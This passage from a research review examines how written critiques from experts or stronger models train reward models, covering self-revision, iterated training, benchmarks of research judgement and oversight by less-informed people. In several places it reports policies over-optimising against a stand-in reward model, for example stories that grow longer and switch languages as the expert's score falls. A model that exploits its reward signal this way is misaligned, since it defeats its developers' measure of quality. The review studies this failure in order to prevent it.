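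Better first answers also make revision riskier. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) separates the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, R, from the share of right answers that it spoils, H. If a is the accuracy before revision, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)R − aH

The same critic and reviser can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose revision corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 4% of right answers wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 13 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses 0.6.

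Results for models reviewing their own work fit this pattern. *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of judgement at turning points in research projects, had five models review their answers twice without feedback. The first review repaired 422 errors and introduced 302, while the second repaired 264 and introduced 305. One model, Terra, saw its score rise from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review, then fall to 42.7% after the second. In *RefineBench* (2025), longer reasoning improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's revisions, but repeated rounds of revision added little.

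One reason is that a request to revise gives the model no new information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people and found that, on objective tasks, a model's unaided revision is much like a fresh attempt.

A wrong draft can also make the next attempt worse. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models incorrect drafts and told them to check each draft before solving the problem. On selected hard competition problems from 2024, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B got 51.9% right without a draft and 17.5% with an incorrect one. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on a similar set from 2025. Accuracy usually fell most for the smaller open-weight models.

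Even when the models were told that the draft was wrong, their new solutions to a number puzzle still resembled its structure. They were not told where the error was, so a critique that located it might have helped more. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly refined its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote over separate attempts kept improving.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines repeated sampling with revision. The model makes several separate attempts, critiques and corrects each one over several rounds, and then takes a majority vote. If a revision spoils one attempt, the majority answer can still be correct.

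Trained critics do better than untrained ones, though their gains also level off. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trained a critic for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and tested it on mathematics problems over five turns. Accuracy rose from 62.4% on the first turn to 70.2% on the second and 71.6% on the third, then slipped to 71.0% and 70.8%. With an untrained critic, accuracy fluctuated between 62% and 66%. The critic's training covered only two turns, which may be why later turns added little.

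Training helps partly by making harmful revisions less common. In *CriticGen* (2026), training a critic raised the share of answers that got better after revision (from 69.5% to 73.2%) and lowered the share that got worse (from 10.8% to 6.7%). The reviser can also learn to avoid harmful changes. *ReCrit* (2026) trained models on how their answers to scientific questions changed after criticism, which raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy after critique from 38.2% to 51.5%, compared with 40.5% for ordinary GRPO.

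Two experiments used critics that reason at length:

- *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to correct another model's answers to 30 competition problems. Before training, it lowered the number of correct answers from seven to six. After training on its own critiques it raised the number to ten, and after training on critiques from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, to twelve. But the drafts came from an older mathematics model, so this does not show that critiques help a model that already reasons at length.
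- Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, did test such a model. Critiques from an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 60 competition problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems. They did not compare this with letting Qwen3-8B revise without critiques, so the second attempt alone could explain the gain.

These experiments mostly use small models and questions with known answers. None pairs a critic trained on human critiques with a frontier reasoning model on open-ended requests, so it is unclear whether the gains from HelpSteer3 would carry over to current models.

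## How few expert critiques are enough?

HelpSteer3 contains about 245,000 critiques, far more than a small group of specialists could write. Ye and Benton tested whether a few thousand critiques could be enough if an expert writes them in rounds, with each round covering the model's latest outputs. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert throughout, so the results apply to critiques written by language models and don't show whether a few thousand from a human expert would be enough.

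### Training in rounds

During training, a cheaper reward model stands in for the expert. In these experiments the stand-in starts as the same model as the policy. The loop works as follows:

1. The policy writes outputs, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The researchers use the critiques to update the stand-in.
3. The policy trains against the stand-in with a method much like GRPO.
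4. Training pauses after a set number of steps, or when checks by the expert show that quality is falling.
5. The expert critiques outputs from the latest policy, and the loop returns to step 2.

Fresh critiques matter because training changes what the policy writes. Ye and Benton showed this by restarting training from the original Qwen policy with stand-ins from different rounds. The stand-ins all agreed with the expert about equally well on the original policy's outputs. But only those from the second and third rounds could produce the full improvement. The first-round stand-in had seen only the original policy's outputs.

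In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied a similar loop with preference labels instead of critiques. A larger reward model took the place of the human judge, and the policy had only 410 million parameters. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest round's labels. Policies that had over-optimised badly were hard to repair, so restarting from the original policy each round was safest. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, which is why some of their methods use expert time for regular checks.

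### Two tasks and one measure

Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. Claude Haiku 4.5 received proposals for AI alignment research and wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment. A Claude Opus model critiqued each output in detail, then scored it out of 100.

To compare methods, Ye and Benton calculated the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (S − S_start) / (S_max − S_start)

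S is the expert's average score after training with the method, S_start is the score before training, and S_max is the score after training directly on the expert's scores. Direct training raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so a method that raised story scores by 13 points would recover a third of the gap. S_max is not a true ceiling, since the researchers chose where to stop direct training, and training further made the outputs too much alike.

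They also trained against a stand-in given the expert's grading prompt but no critiques. This recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. Haiku was already a useful judge of research plans, which left less for critiques to add.

### Critiques in the grading prompt

The method that needed the fewest critiques put the expert's judgement into the stand-in's prompt without changing the stand-in's weights. In one version, the expert model read ten graded outputs and wrote a rubric for the stand-in to follow. In another, the prompt contained five complete examples of the expert's grading.

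For stories, rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap, or about 14 points, with roughly 3,000 expert samples, each consisting of one output with its critique and score. Complete examples mostly failed, although giving each story topic its own examples also recovered about 35%, with around 5,000 samples. For research plans, rubrics again recovered about 35%, but the ordinary grading prompt recovered 39%.

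Teaching the stand-in took very few of the 3,000 samples. The researchers measured how well each of 20 candidate rubrics agreed with the expert on 800 graded stories, then combined the best three. They also collected about 100 expert samples every 50 training steps to check for over-optimisation. A developer could save most of the expert's time by skipping these measurements, but would then not know when to stop training.

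Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Later rubrics did not restore the stand-in's original level of agreement with the expert. The stand-in also began to score most stories near the maximum, which gave GRPO little training signal.

### Fine-tuning on the critiques

Supervised fine-tuning did much better. It trained the stand-in to reproduce the expert's written critique, score and reasoning about the score. The table converts the paper's ratios into approximate numbers of samples, and into the time one person working full time would need at ten minutes per sample.

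| Task and method | Share of gap recovered | Expert samples | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, direct training on expert scores | 100% | 150,000 | 12 years |
| Stories, rubrics | Up to 35% | 3,000 | 3 months |
| Stories, fine-tuning with least data | About 80% | 7,500 | 7 months |
| Stories, fine-tuning with most data | 100% | 50,000 | 4 years |
| Plans, direct training on expert scores | 100% | 100,000 | 8 years |
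| Plans, rubrics | About 35% | 3,300 | 3 months |
| Plans, fine-tuning | 100% | 10,000 | 10 months |

The story figures are based on the statement that 3,000 samples is about 50 times fewer than direct training needed. The plan figures are rougher because the paper gives only an order of magnitude for direct training, so the 100,000 in the table is an assumption.

For stories, the smallest version of fine-tuning started with 3,000 samples and added 1,500 at each update, while the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000. A middle version with three times as much data as the smallest also recovered about 80%. The researchers attribute the shortfall in the two smaller versions mainly to unstable training in later rounds, which better settings might prevent.

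With few samples, fine-tuning lowered the stand-in's agreement with the expert. Agreement rose above its original level only with more samples and repeated passes over them. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large first batch. They say that somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples are needed, so a team with 200 critiques from a pharmacist could not expect this method to work.

People may have to supply even more than 7,500 samples, because Claude Opus wrote a long, specific critique every time, while the finance professionals in Ling and colleagues' study averaged 12 words. *EnGRICH* used more critiques, extending 12,000 human ones to label-only data, but the human critiques were probably much shorter than Claude Opus's.

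### Critiques compared with scores alone

For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a stand-in on only the expert's scores. It predicted a score without writing a critique, and had as much training data as the largest version of fine-tuning. In every round, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. Each update restored the stand-in's close agreement with the expert, but that agreement soon collapsed. The stand-in trained on full written gradings held up far better, with 800 steps between updates.

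They then tried the opposite, critiques without scores:

1. The stand-in reads a story together with the expert's critique.
2. It writes its own grading of the story, including a score.
3. The researchers discard any grading that mentions the expert's critique.
4. The stand-in trains to write the remaining gradings from the story alone.

With the smallest amount of data, giving the stand-in only the expert's critiques recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as giving it the expert's scores too. Scores alone did much worse, even with more than six times as much data. This is the most direct evidence that written critiques make a reward model harder to exploit. It also suggests that experts could skip the scoring, which many people find hard to do consistently on a 100-point scale.

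But the score-only stand-in also differed in that it gave a number without first writing out any reasons. Some of the robustness may come from reasoning before scoring, regardless of whose judgement the model learned from. A fairer comparison would use a generative reward model that writes its own critiques and trains only on the expert's scores. The expert's critiques may also have revealed roughly what score it would give. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because each method had only one or two training runs and scores alone were tested only on stories.

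Wang and colleagues found that reward models which output only a score scored higher on benchmarks than generative ones at around 7 to 8 billion parameters, although generative models gained more from increased size. One score-only model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7% on their seven benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF. But accuracy on fixed benchmark answers does not measure whether a reward model stays reliable when a policy is trained against it. This limitation also applies to the estimate that one critique is worth 40 preference pairs.

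### Predicting whether a stand-in will work

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Ye and Benton looked for a way to judge a stand-in before training against it. They used the correlation between the expert's advantages and the stand-in's. Suppose both score four stories on the same topic, and the advantage is simply the difference from the scorer's average:

| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Stand-in's score | Stand-in's advantage |
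|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −15 | 70 | −5 |
| B | 50 | −5 | 60 | −15 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 80 | 5 |
| D | 70 | 15 | 90 | 15 |

For each prompt, the correlation is:

ρ = Σ A_exp A_pr / √( Σ A_exp² × Σ A_pr² )

A_exp is the expert's advantage for a story, and A_pr is the stand-in's. Here ρ is 400/500, or 0.8. The stand-in's scores average 20 points higher than the expert's, but this makes no difference because GRPO subtracts the average. The researchers then average ρ over many prompts.

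A positive correlation should help because one small training step changes the probability of each output, π(y), roughly in proportion to the stand-in's advantage:

Δπ(y) ≈ η π(y) A_pr(y)

Here η is the step size. The expert's average score changes by about η times the average of A_exp × A_pr. If the four stories are equally likely and η is 0.01, the probability of story D rises from 0.25 to about 0.29 and that of story B falls to about 0.21. The average of A_exp × A_pr is 100, so the expert's average score rises by one point, from 55 to 56.

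In practice, these estimates were too optimistic, overwhelmingly predicting improvement even while the expert's score was falling. The formula describes a small change in the probabilities of outputs that the policy already writes, and it treats each probability as if it could change independently. Ye and Benton suggest that gains and losses are also uneven, because a policy can suddenly become incoherent, make things up or write far too much. In one run, the stories rapidly grew longer and began switching languages, and the expert's score dropped sharply.

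The correlation was more useful for comparing stand-ins made in the same way. Rubrics with higher correlations usually led to larger improvements. Complete examples in the prompt could also produce high correlations, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. Measuring the correlation cleanly took about 1,000 expert samples, a third of all those the rubric method used for stories.

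### Other evidence that written feedback saves data

Before Ye and Benton's work, researchers had tried to train models with less data. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023) fine-tuned a 40-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 records of written human feedback. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024) matched PPO on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

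A newer experiment used far fewer judgements, and these came from people. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Subject-matter experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as preserving the question's meaning and naming the key people or things in it. A language model applied the rubric throughout training, alongside an automatic measure of search success.

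With the rubric, the search system placed an answer among its top three results for 74.0% of test questions, compared with 71.9% both with the automatic measure alone and without any rewriting. The whole gain, which was small, therefore came from the rubric. But the comparison did not include a rubric written without experts, and a language model might well have suggested the same four criteria. The researchers work at the investment company Vanguard and had financial search in mind, but they tested the method on a public set of general questions, where specialist knowledge probably matters less.

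Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, compared training agents on critiques with training them on corrections of the same mistakes. Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as changing a flight booking or buying a product online. Gemma 4 31B reviewed each agent's attempts, wrote a critique of every wrong action and supplied the correct action. Agents trained on the critiques alone did better than agents trained on the corrections alone in all eight comparisons, by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The gap was 17.7 points in one comparison and averaged 3.1 in the other seven.

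The reviewer could see information that an expert judging a short story or a research plan does not have, such as the correct actions and the criteria for success. Without this information, its critiques were less useful, and the agents' success rate fell by 7.5 points on average.

Critiques can also teach a model to answer well the first time. In Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, a model answers a prompt, reads a critique from a judge and tries again. It then learns to produce the better second answer from the original prompt alone. To calculate each second attempt's advantage, Song and colleagues subtract the first attempts' average reward from its reward. If a quarter of first attempts succeed and all four second attempts succeed, each second attempt gets an advantage of 0.75. Subtracting the second attempts' own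 average would give each an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing.

This method and another, which trains the model to predict the critiques, beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. But both need a critique of every first attempt in training, so the model learns more from each critique, but people must still write just as many.

Experts may not need to explain every judgement, however. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested this in tasks that did not involve judging text. On an unfamiliar version of one task, a reward model trained with reasons for only a quarter of its preference pairs was 78.3% accurate, compared with 82.0% with reasons for every pair and 54.0% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on labels alone. Explaining some preferences can therefore help a reward model learn which feature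 accounts for many of the others, at least when the same few features matter throughout.

### Choosing which outputs experts review

A limited number of critiques might help more if experts critiqued the most informative outputs. Ye and Benton compared random selection with two alternatives. One chose the outputs for which the stand-in's repeated scores varied most, and the other chose those for which its advantages differed most from the expert's. The second alternative saves no expert time, because the expert must first grade every candidate.

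Neither alternative improved the stand-in's agreement with the expert. But the test covered only rubrics and examples in prompts, which use five to ten samples at a time, so it provides little evidence about choosing thousands of samples for fine-tuning. A modest benefit could also have gone unnoticed, because two prompts made from the same samples differed more than the selection methods did on average.

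Studies disagree about whether choosing which preference labels to collect works better than selecting them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with DPO on newly generated answers, and found no consistent benefit over random selection. The selection method also made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long, though it protected one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional severe losses of general ability.

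*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system with fewer than 20,000 labels matched a conventional method that used 200,000. The researchers added 100 small predictors to a reward model. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the system requested a label for the pair on which the predictors disagreed most. Some of the reduction in labels came from updating the policy and reward model continuously, but choosing pairs this way added to it. The human choices were simulated by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper also predicts a thousandfold reduction, but this is an extrapolation to a million labels.

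The difference may come from how each method chose its pairs. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, but then took the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which the policy already distinguished clearly. Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs whose order the reward model was still uncertain about. Ye and Benton's measure of variation may have captured random noise in one model's scoring more than gaps in its knowledge.

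Selecting outputs by uncertainty can also miss errors that the predictors share. If all 100 predictors miss the danger in the ibuprofen answer, they will not disagree about it, so the system would not send it to a pharmacist. *RLTHF* (2025) sends many of the least reliable AI-generated labels to people, but automatically reverses those that conflict most strongly with the dominant pattern. If that pattern is wrong, this could overturn a rare correct label before any expert sees it. Spending part of the expert's time on randomly chosen outputs would give the expert some chance of seeing such errors.

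## How reliable is expert judgement as the standard?

Ye and Benton's expert was a single language model, which applied roughly the same standards to every output. Human experts disagree with one another, sometimes even about whether an output is good. Both what a reward model learns and its measured accuracy therefore depend on which experts supplied the labels.

### What 77% agreement does to labels and scores

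Suppose that in each pair of research proposals, most of a large group of experts would prefer the same one. An individual expert picks that proposal 77% of the time, so if one expert labels each pair, 23% of the labels are wrong by the majority's standard.

Let a be the share of pairs on which a reward model matches the consensus. If its errors are independent of the expert's, its measured accuracy is:

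measured accuracy = 0.77a + 0.23(1 − a)

The last term covers pairs on which the model and the label are both wrong, so the model gets credit for an error. A perfect model would score 77%, and one that guessed at random would score 50%. A score of 60% would mean the model matched the consensus on about 69% of pairs. A second human expert would score only 65% (0.77² + 0.23²).

A reward model can still learn which of the two proposals is better from labels with random errors, although the errors shrink the difference between their scores. With enough labels, a Bradley-Terry model would learn a difference of about 1.21, because σ(1.21) is 0.77. Detecting a weak preference would take about 3.4 times as many labels as it would without errors (1/0.54², where 0.54 is 0.77 − 0.23). Collecting more labels on the same pair also helps, because the majority of three independent experts would match the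 consensus 87% of the time, and the majority of five 92%.

All of this holds only if the errors are random. Suppose instead that 77 out of 100 reviewers prefer the ibuprofen answer because it is clear and polite, while the other 23 reject it because they know ibuprofen interacts with warfarin. The reward model would again learn a difference of 1.21, this time in favour of the dangerous answer, and more labels would only make the result more certain. The labels look the same in both cases, so only the reviewers' reasons could show which case it was.

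### How TASTE collected judgements

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a test of whether models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. The process had five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals by human researchers and worked out questions that might have prompted them. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. For each one, Opus wrote three new proposals of 200 to 250 words.
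2. Four researchers separately scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (good enough for a full-time alignment researcher). They also wrote comments and rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.
3. The four researchers split into two pairs. The partners discussed their disagreements, and then each revised their own scores.
4. Baig and colleagues looked for two proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.
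5. They limited each proposal to ten comparisons. Without this limit, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of the 166 comparisons.

TASTE's filter left 92 comparisons covering 50 proposals. It uses one researcher's scores and confidence, whereas HelpSteer3's filter keeps the judgements that are most alike. Agreement with other researchers is therefore a real test of TASTE's labels, although the team checked the filter's settings on the same data, which could slightly inflate the result.

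To estimate that agreement, Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from the pair of researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller. The higher score matched the label in 77% of the 85 comparisons without a tie. The two scores often came from different people, who may use the scale differently, so the team thinks 77% slightly underestimates agreement. On the 50 comparisons where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Enforcing the ten-comparison limit by removing comparisons at random would have given anything from 70% to 82%.

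This 77% is agreement between two sets of expert judgements, not between one expert and a consensus. If both sets are equally reliable and err independently, each matches the consensus about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A model that always matched the consensus would then score about 87% on TASTE, or more if the filtered labels are the more reliable set. So 77% estimates how well a researcher would do, and a model could score higher.

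It also applies only to clear-cut cases. Across all the judgements the researchers made alone, agreement between proposals for the same question was 53%, barely above chance. A reward model for everyday research use would also have to judge the harder cases.

### Did discussion improve judgement?

Partners who talk to each other may agree more because one gives way. Baig and colleagues could avoid this effect by comparing each researcher with the two people in the other pair. The table shows how often researchers from different pairs agreed about proposals for the same question.

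| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly, though it should have risen if discussion had generally improved the researchers' judgement. Conformity between partners would produce much the same result, because two people can come to agree with each other without moving closer to other people's opinions.

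After discussion, agreement rose only for strong-confidence judgements. Perhaps researchers learned more about when to be confident than about which proposal was better. Someone who discovers that they misread a proposal can lower their confidence, which removes that judgement from the strong-confidence group. But the nine-point rise could easily be chance, since there were only 76 strong-confidence comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

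Even a reliable rise in agreement would not show that the researchers' judgements had become more accurate. The researchers came from a fellowship programme and a research centre that both specialise in AI safety, and they may share assumptions that discussion reinforces. Baig and colleagues cite earlier work in which discussion in small, independent groups made collective answers more accurate. However, accuracy can be tested only against known answers, and there were none for these proposals.

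Keeping the pairs apart was still worthwhile. If all four researchers had talked together, no one would have been left to check the result, and four labels might have given little more information than one.

### Ten minutes per proposal

Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. That is enough time to read a 250-word proposal several times, but not to search the literature or think through how an experiment might fail. Researchers were also told to judge as mentors would in a brainstorming discussion, so their labels are informed first impressions.

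More time would probably have removed some of the disagreement. In 17% of the disagreements that came up in discussion, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time might also have changed the labels, including those on which everyone agreed. A proposal that seems original after ten minutes may turn out to repeat a published experiment. Hurried judges can all miss this, so high agreement between them doesn't show that a label is right.

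### What the models scored

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models in August 2026, at 60%. The others scored between about 41% and 59%, within the range expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% when set to low reasoning effort, so extra reasoning seems to have helped it. Most of the other leading models did not improve consistently with more effort.

With 92 comparisons, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If 19 models each guessed once per comparison, the best would score at least 60% about half the time. The researchers averaged each score over two versions of the prompt, which makes such a lucky score less likely but still possible. The comparisons also share proposals, so they provide less information than 92 unrelated ones would.

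One bias explains part of the gap between the models and the researchers. People using the scoring guide were supposed to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models still favored proposals that answered it well. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 comparisons between proposals for the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 comparisons between proposals for different questions.

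The human figure also comes from scores that researchers had revised after talking to a colleague, while each model worked alone. TASTE therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would do worse than one researcher making a quick decision.

Newer models may be doing worse on TASTE. Zvi reports in *AI #195*, a November 2026 newsletter, that without a shortcut he doesn't specify, scores have been declining over time and have fallen below chance, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who supplied the labels.

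A score just under 50% would mean nothing on a test this small. A score below 40% would be more surprising, but if 19 models all guessed, the chance of at least one scoring that low would be a little over one in three. A model that stayed below chance on many more comparisons would have learned something systematic, because always choosing the proposal it rejected would beat chance.

A decline across many models would be harder to attribute to luck, but every model in TASTE judges the same comparisons, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. Newer models could be getting worse at judging research, or they could be agreeing less with that researcher's preferences. TASTE is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

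### SoundnessBench and the reviewers' verdict

Scientists' conference reviews already provide a much larger set of expert judgements. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. ICLR reviewers score soundness separately from originality and presentation.

Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labelled a paper sound if its average score was at least 3 and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the papers in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. The final set contains 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

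Twelve models judged every proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with strict instructions to reject anything not clearly strong. The table shows their average results.

| Prompt | Unsound proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt made the models harsher but no better overall at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average of the share of unsound proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved was 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 went from approving about three-quarters of the sound proposals to rejecting every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the strict prompt, rejecting 72% of unsound proposals and approving 66% of sound ones.

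General leniency would do little harm in a reward model that only compares outputs, because only the difference between scores counts. It matters when a model decides by itself whether an experiment is good enough to run.

The labels come from reviewers who read the whole paper, including the results, while the models saw only the plan. Filtering for agreement between reviewers can't fix this mismatch. A reviewer may have given a low score because of a fault in the analysis, in which case a model that approved the plan could be right. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' extra information does not fully explain the models' leniency. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so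 it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

### Planting the flaw

Researchers don't need experts to supply the right answer if they insert the error themselves, as OpenAI's contractors did when they planted bugs for CriticGPT. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to experimental design in *Tampered ML*. They took experiments from prominent papers at three machine learning conferences and had a language model describe each one in about 1,000 words. The model then planned a methodological flaw and edited the description to introduce it, typically changing about 2% of the text.

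In some pairs, for example, the flawed version changes two things at once, so it's impossible to tell which of them caused the result. In others, the method under test gets information from the test data. Automatic checks removed edits that did not change the experiment or that were easy to spot because of odd wording. The researchers also dropped pairs that were easy for some of the models, which left 1,858, so the scores describe performance on the harder flaws.

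The label is correct if the edit made the original experiment worse, even if the original was flawed. This is easier to establish than which of two unrelated proposals is better, but the label can still be wrong. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in the field check a sample, and estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). If a perfect judge made consistent but arbitrary choices on the invalid pairs, it would match about half of those labels and score about 93% overall.

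Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order. It got credit only if it chose the sound version both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer some, and counting those as errors would lower its score to 73.5%.

Presentation order made a large difference to weaker models. Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it was right in only one order for about 46% of pairs. Models whose answers changed with the order were usually right when the sound version came first. In TASTE, reversing two proposals also shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

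When a model was right in only one order, its correct choice was seldom a lucky guess. Ebadian and colleagues had another model compare the reasons given in these cases with the planted flaw. Opus 4.6 had correctly identified the flaw in 92% of its cases. It could therefore explain what was wrong with a design and still choose that design when the order changed. One model called a rule for excluding failed runs a red flag in one order and praised the same rule in the other.

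Models also favoured flawed designs when the flaw looked like good practice. In one case, a model's critique identified that the flawed design leaked information to the method under test, but the model still chose that design because the proposal disclosed the leak. A person relying on that critique would see the flaw along with a reason to ignore it. For any reward model that compares pairs, judging each pair in both orders is a simple safeguard, and pairs with conflicting verdicts could go to an expert.

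### Agreement with experts and detection of a known fault

| Test | What decides the right answer | How that answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | A confident researcher's scores after discussion | Researchers may share a mistaken view |
| SoundnessBench | Soundness scores on which reviewers agree | Reviewers saw results that the models did not |
| Tampered ML | A flaw that a model planted | Planted flaws may differ from natural ones |

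A high score on TASTE would show that a model can predict what researchers like, but not that it judges research better than they do, because the benchmark would count any improvement on the experts' view as an error. A high score on *Tampered ML* would show that a model can recognise certain faults, including some that a hurried expert might miss. A model could recognise all of these faults and still be unable to tell which of two sound experiments is worth running.

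This helps explain how Opus 5 could score near chance on TASTE and among the best on *Tampered ML*. The contrast shows how much a conclusion about "research judgement" depends on the standard, but it does not prove that the model lacks taste, because the scores use different scales and the tasks differ in several ways.

Experimental results offer another standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a model needs to reach a given result on eight AI research tasks, with a separate model writing the code. The best human attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because results decided the score, the test could show a model outperforming the experts. But it gave every model the research problem, so it did not measure the choice between problems, which is a large part of what TASTE covers. Experiments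 also cannot yet settle the value of many safety proposals, because those proposals concern future systems.

### Disagreement and merged critiques

Averaging is the right response to disagreement if experts are all trying to see the same thing and sometimes miss it. If they know different things or want different things, an average can discard the most useful judgement. The recorded TASTE discussions give a rough idea of how often each happens. A language model sorted the causes of disagreement as follows:

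| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| One did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They expected different results, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility or originality | 21% |
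| Other reasons | 19% |

Problems with reading or with the question account for 28% of the disagreement, and differences in knowledge, expectations or values account for 53%. Treating all of it as noise would clearly be a mistake, even though the disagreements may not have been sorted perfectly.

The right way to merge critiques depends on why the experts disagree. A misreading can be dropped once someone checks the text. If one researcher knows that an earlier paper already ran the experiment, that point should be kept even if three colleagues missed it, because anyone can look up the paper. A majority vote or HelpSteer3's agreement filter would remove it.

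Critiques are harder to merge when experts predict different results. If one researcher expects a technique to generalise and another doesn't, nobody can tell who is wrong until someone runs the experiment. A merged critique can state both predictions and what would decide between them. Training a critic on only one prediction would teach it false confidence, and training it on a vague compromise would teach it nothing that a person could test.

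When experts disagree because they value different things, even a correctly calculated average of their scores may not reflect any expert's view. Suppose one researcher gives an ambitious but difficult project a 5 and another gives it a 1, while both give a routine project a 3. Both projects average 3, so a reward model trained on the averages would learn that they are equally good, although neither researcher thinks so. Training a separate score for each set of priorities would preserve the disagreement, and the developer would then have to choose openly between those priorities.

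Separate scores need enough labels from each expert, and a reward model could still learn to match an expert's verdicts on familiar topics without learning the reasons given in the critiques. Baig and colleagues saw a similar problem when they put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt. Models often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

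## Do critiques help when the overseer knows less than the model?

The researchers who labelled TASTE's proposals often disagreed, but they all understood what they were judging. An overseer who knows less than the model may be unable to check the model's answer or a critique of it. Earlier experiments hardly tested this situation, because the reviewers who used critiques in the CriticGPT study and in Saunders and colleagues' study could have judged most outputs without help, given enough time.

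### Questioning a model about unfamiliar subjects

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments in which people answered two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants had help from a model they knew was usually but not always right. Anyone who always accepted the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time, so oversight improves on the model only if people score higher than that.

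In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, questioned an early GPT-3.5 model, and then gave a new estimate. They could not search the web. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each option.

Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, which was still below the model's own 75% (p = 0.007). People who had read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

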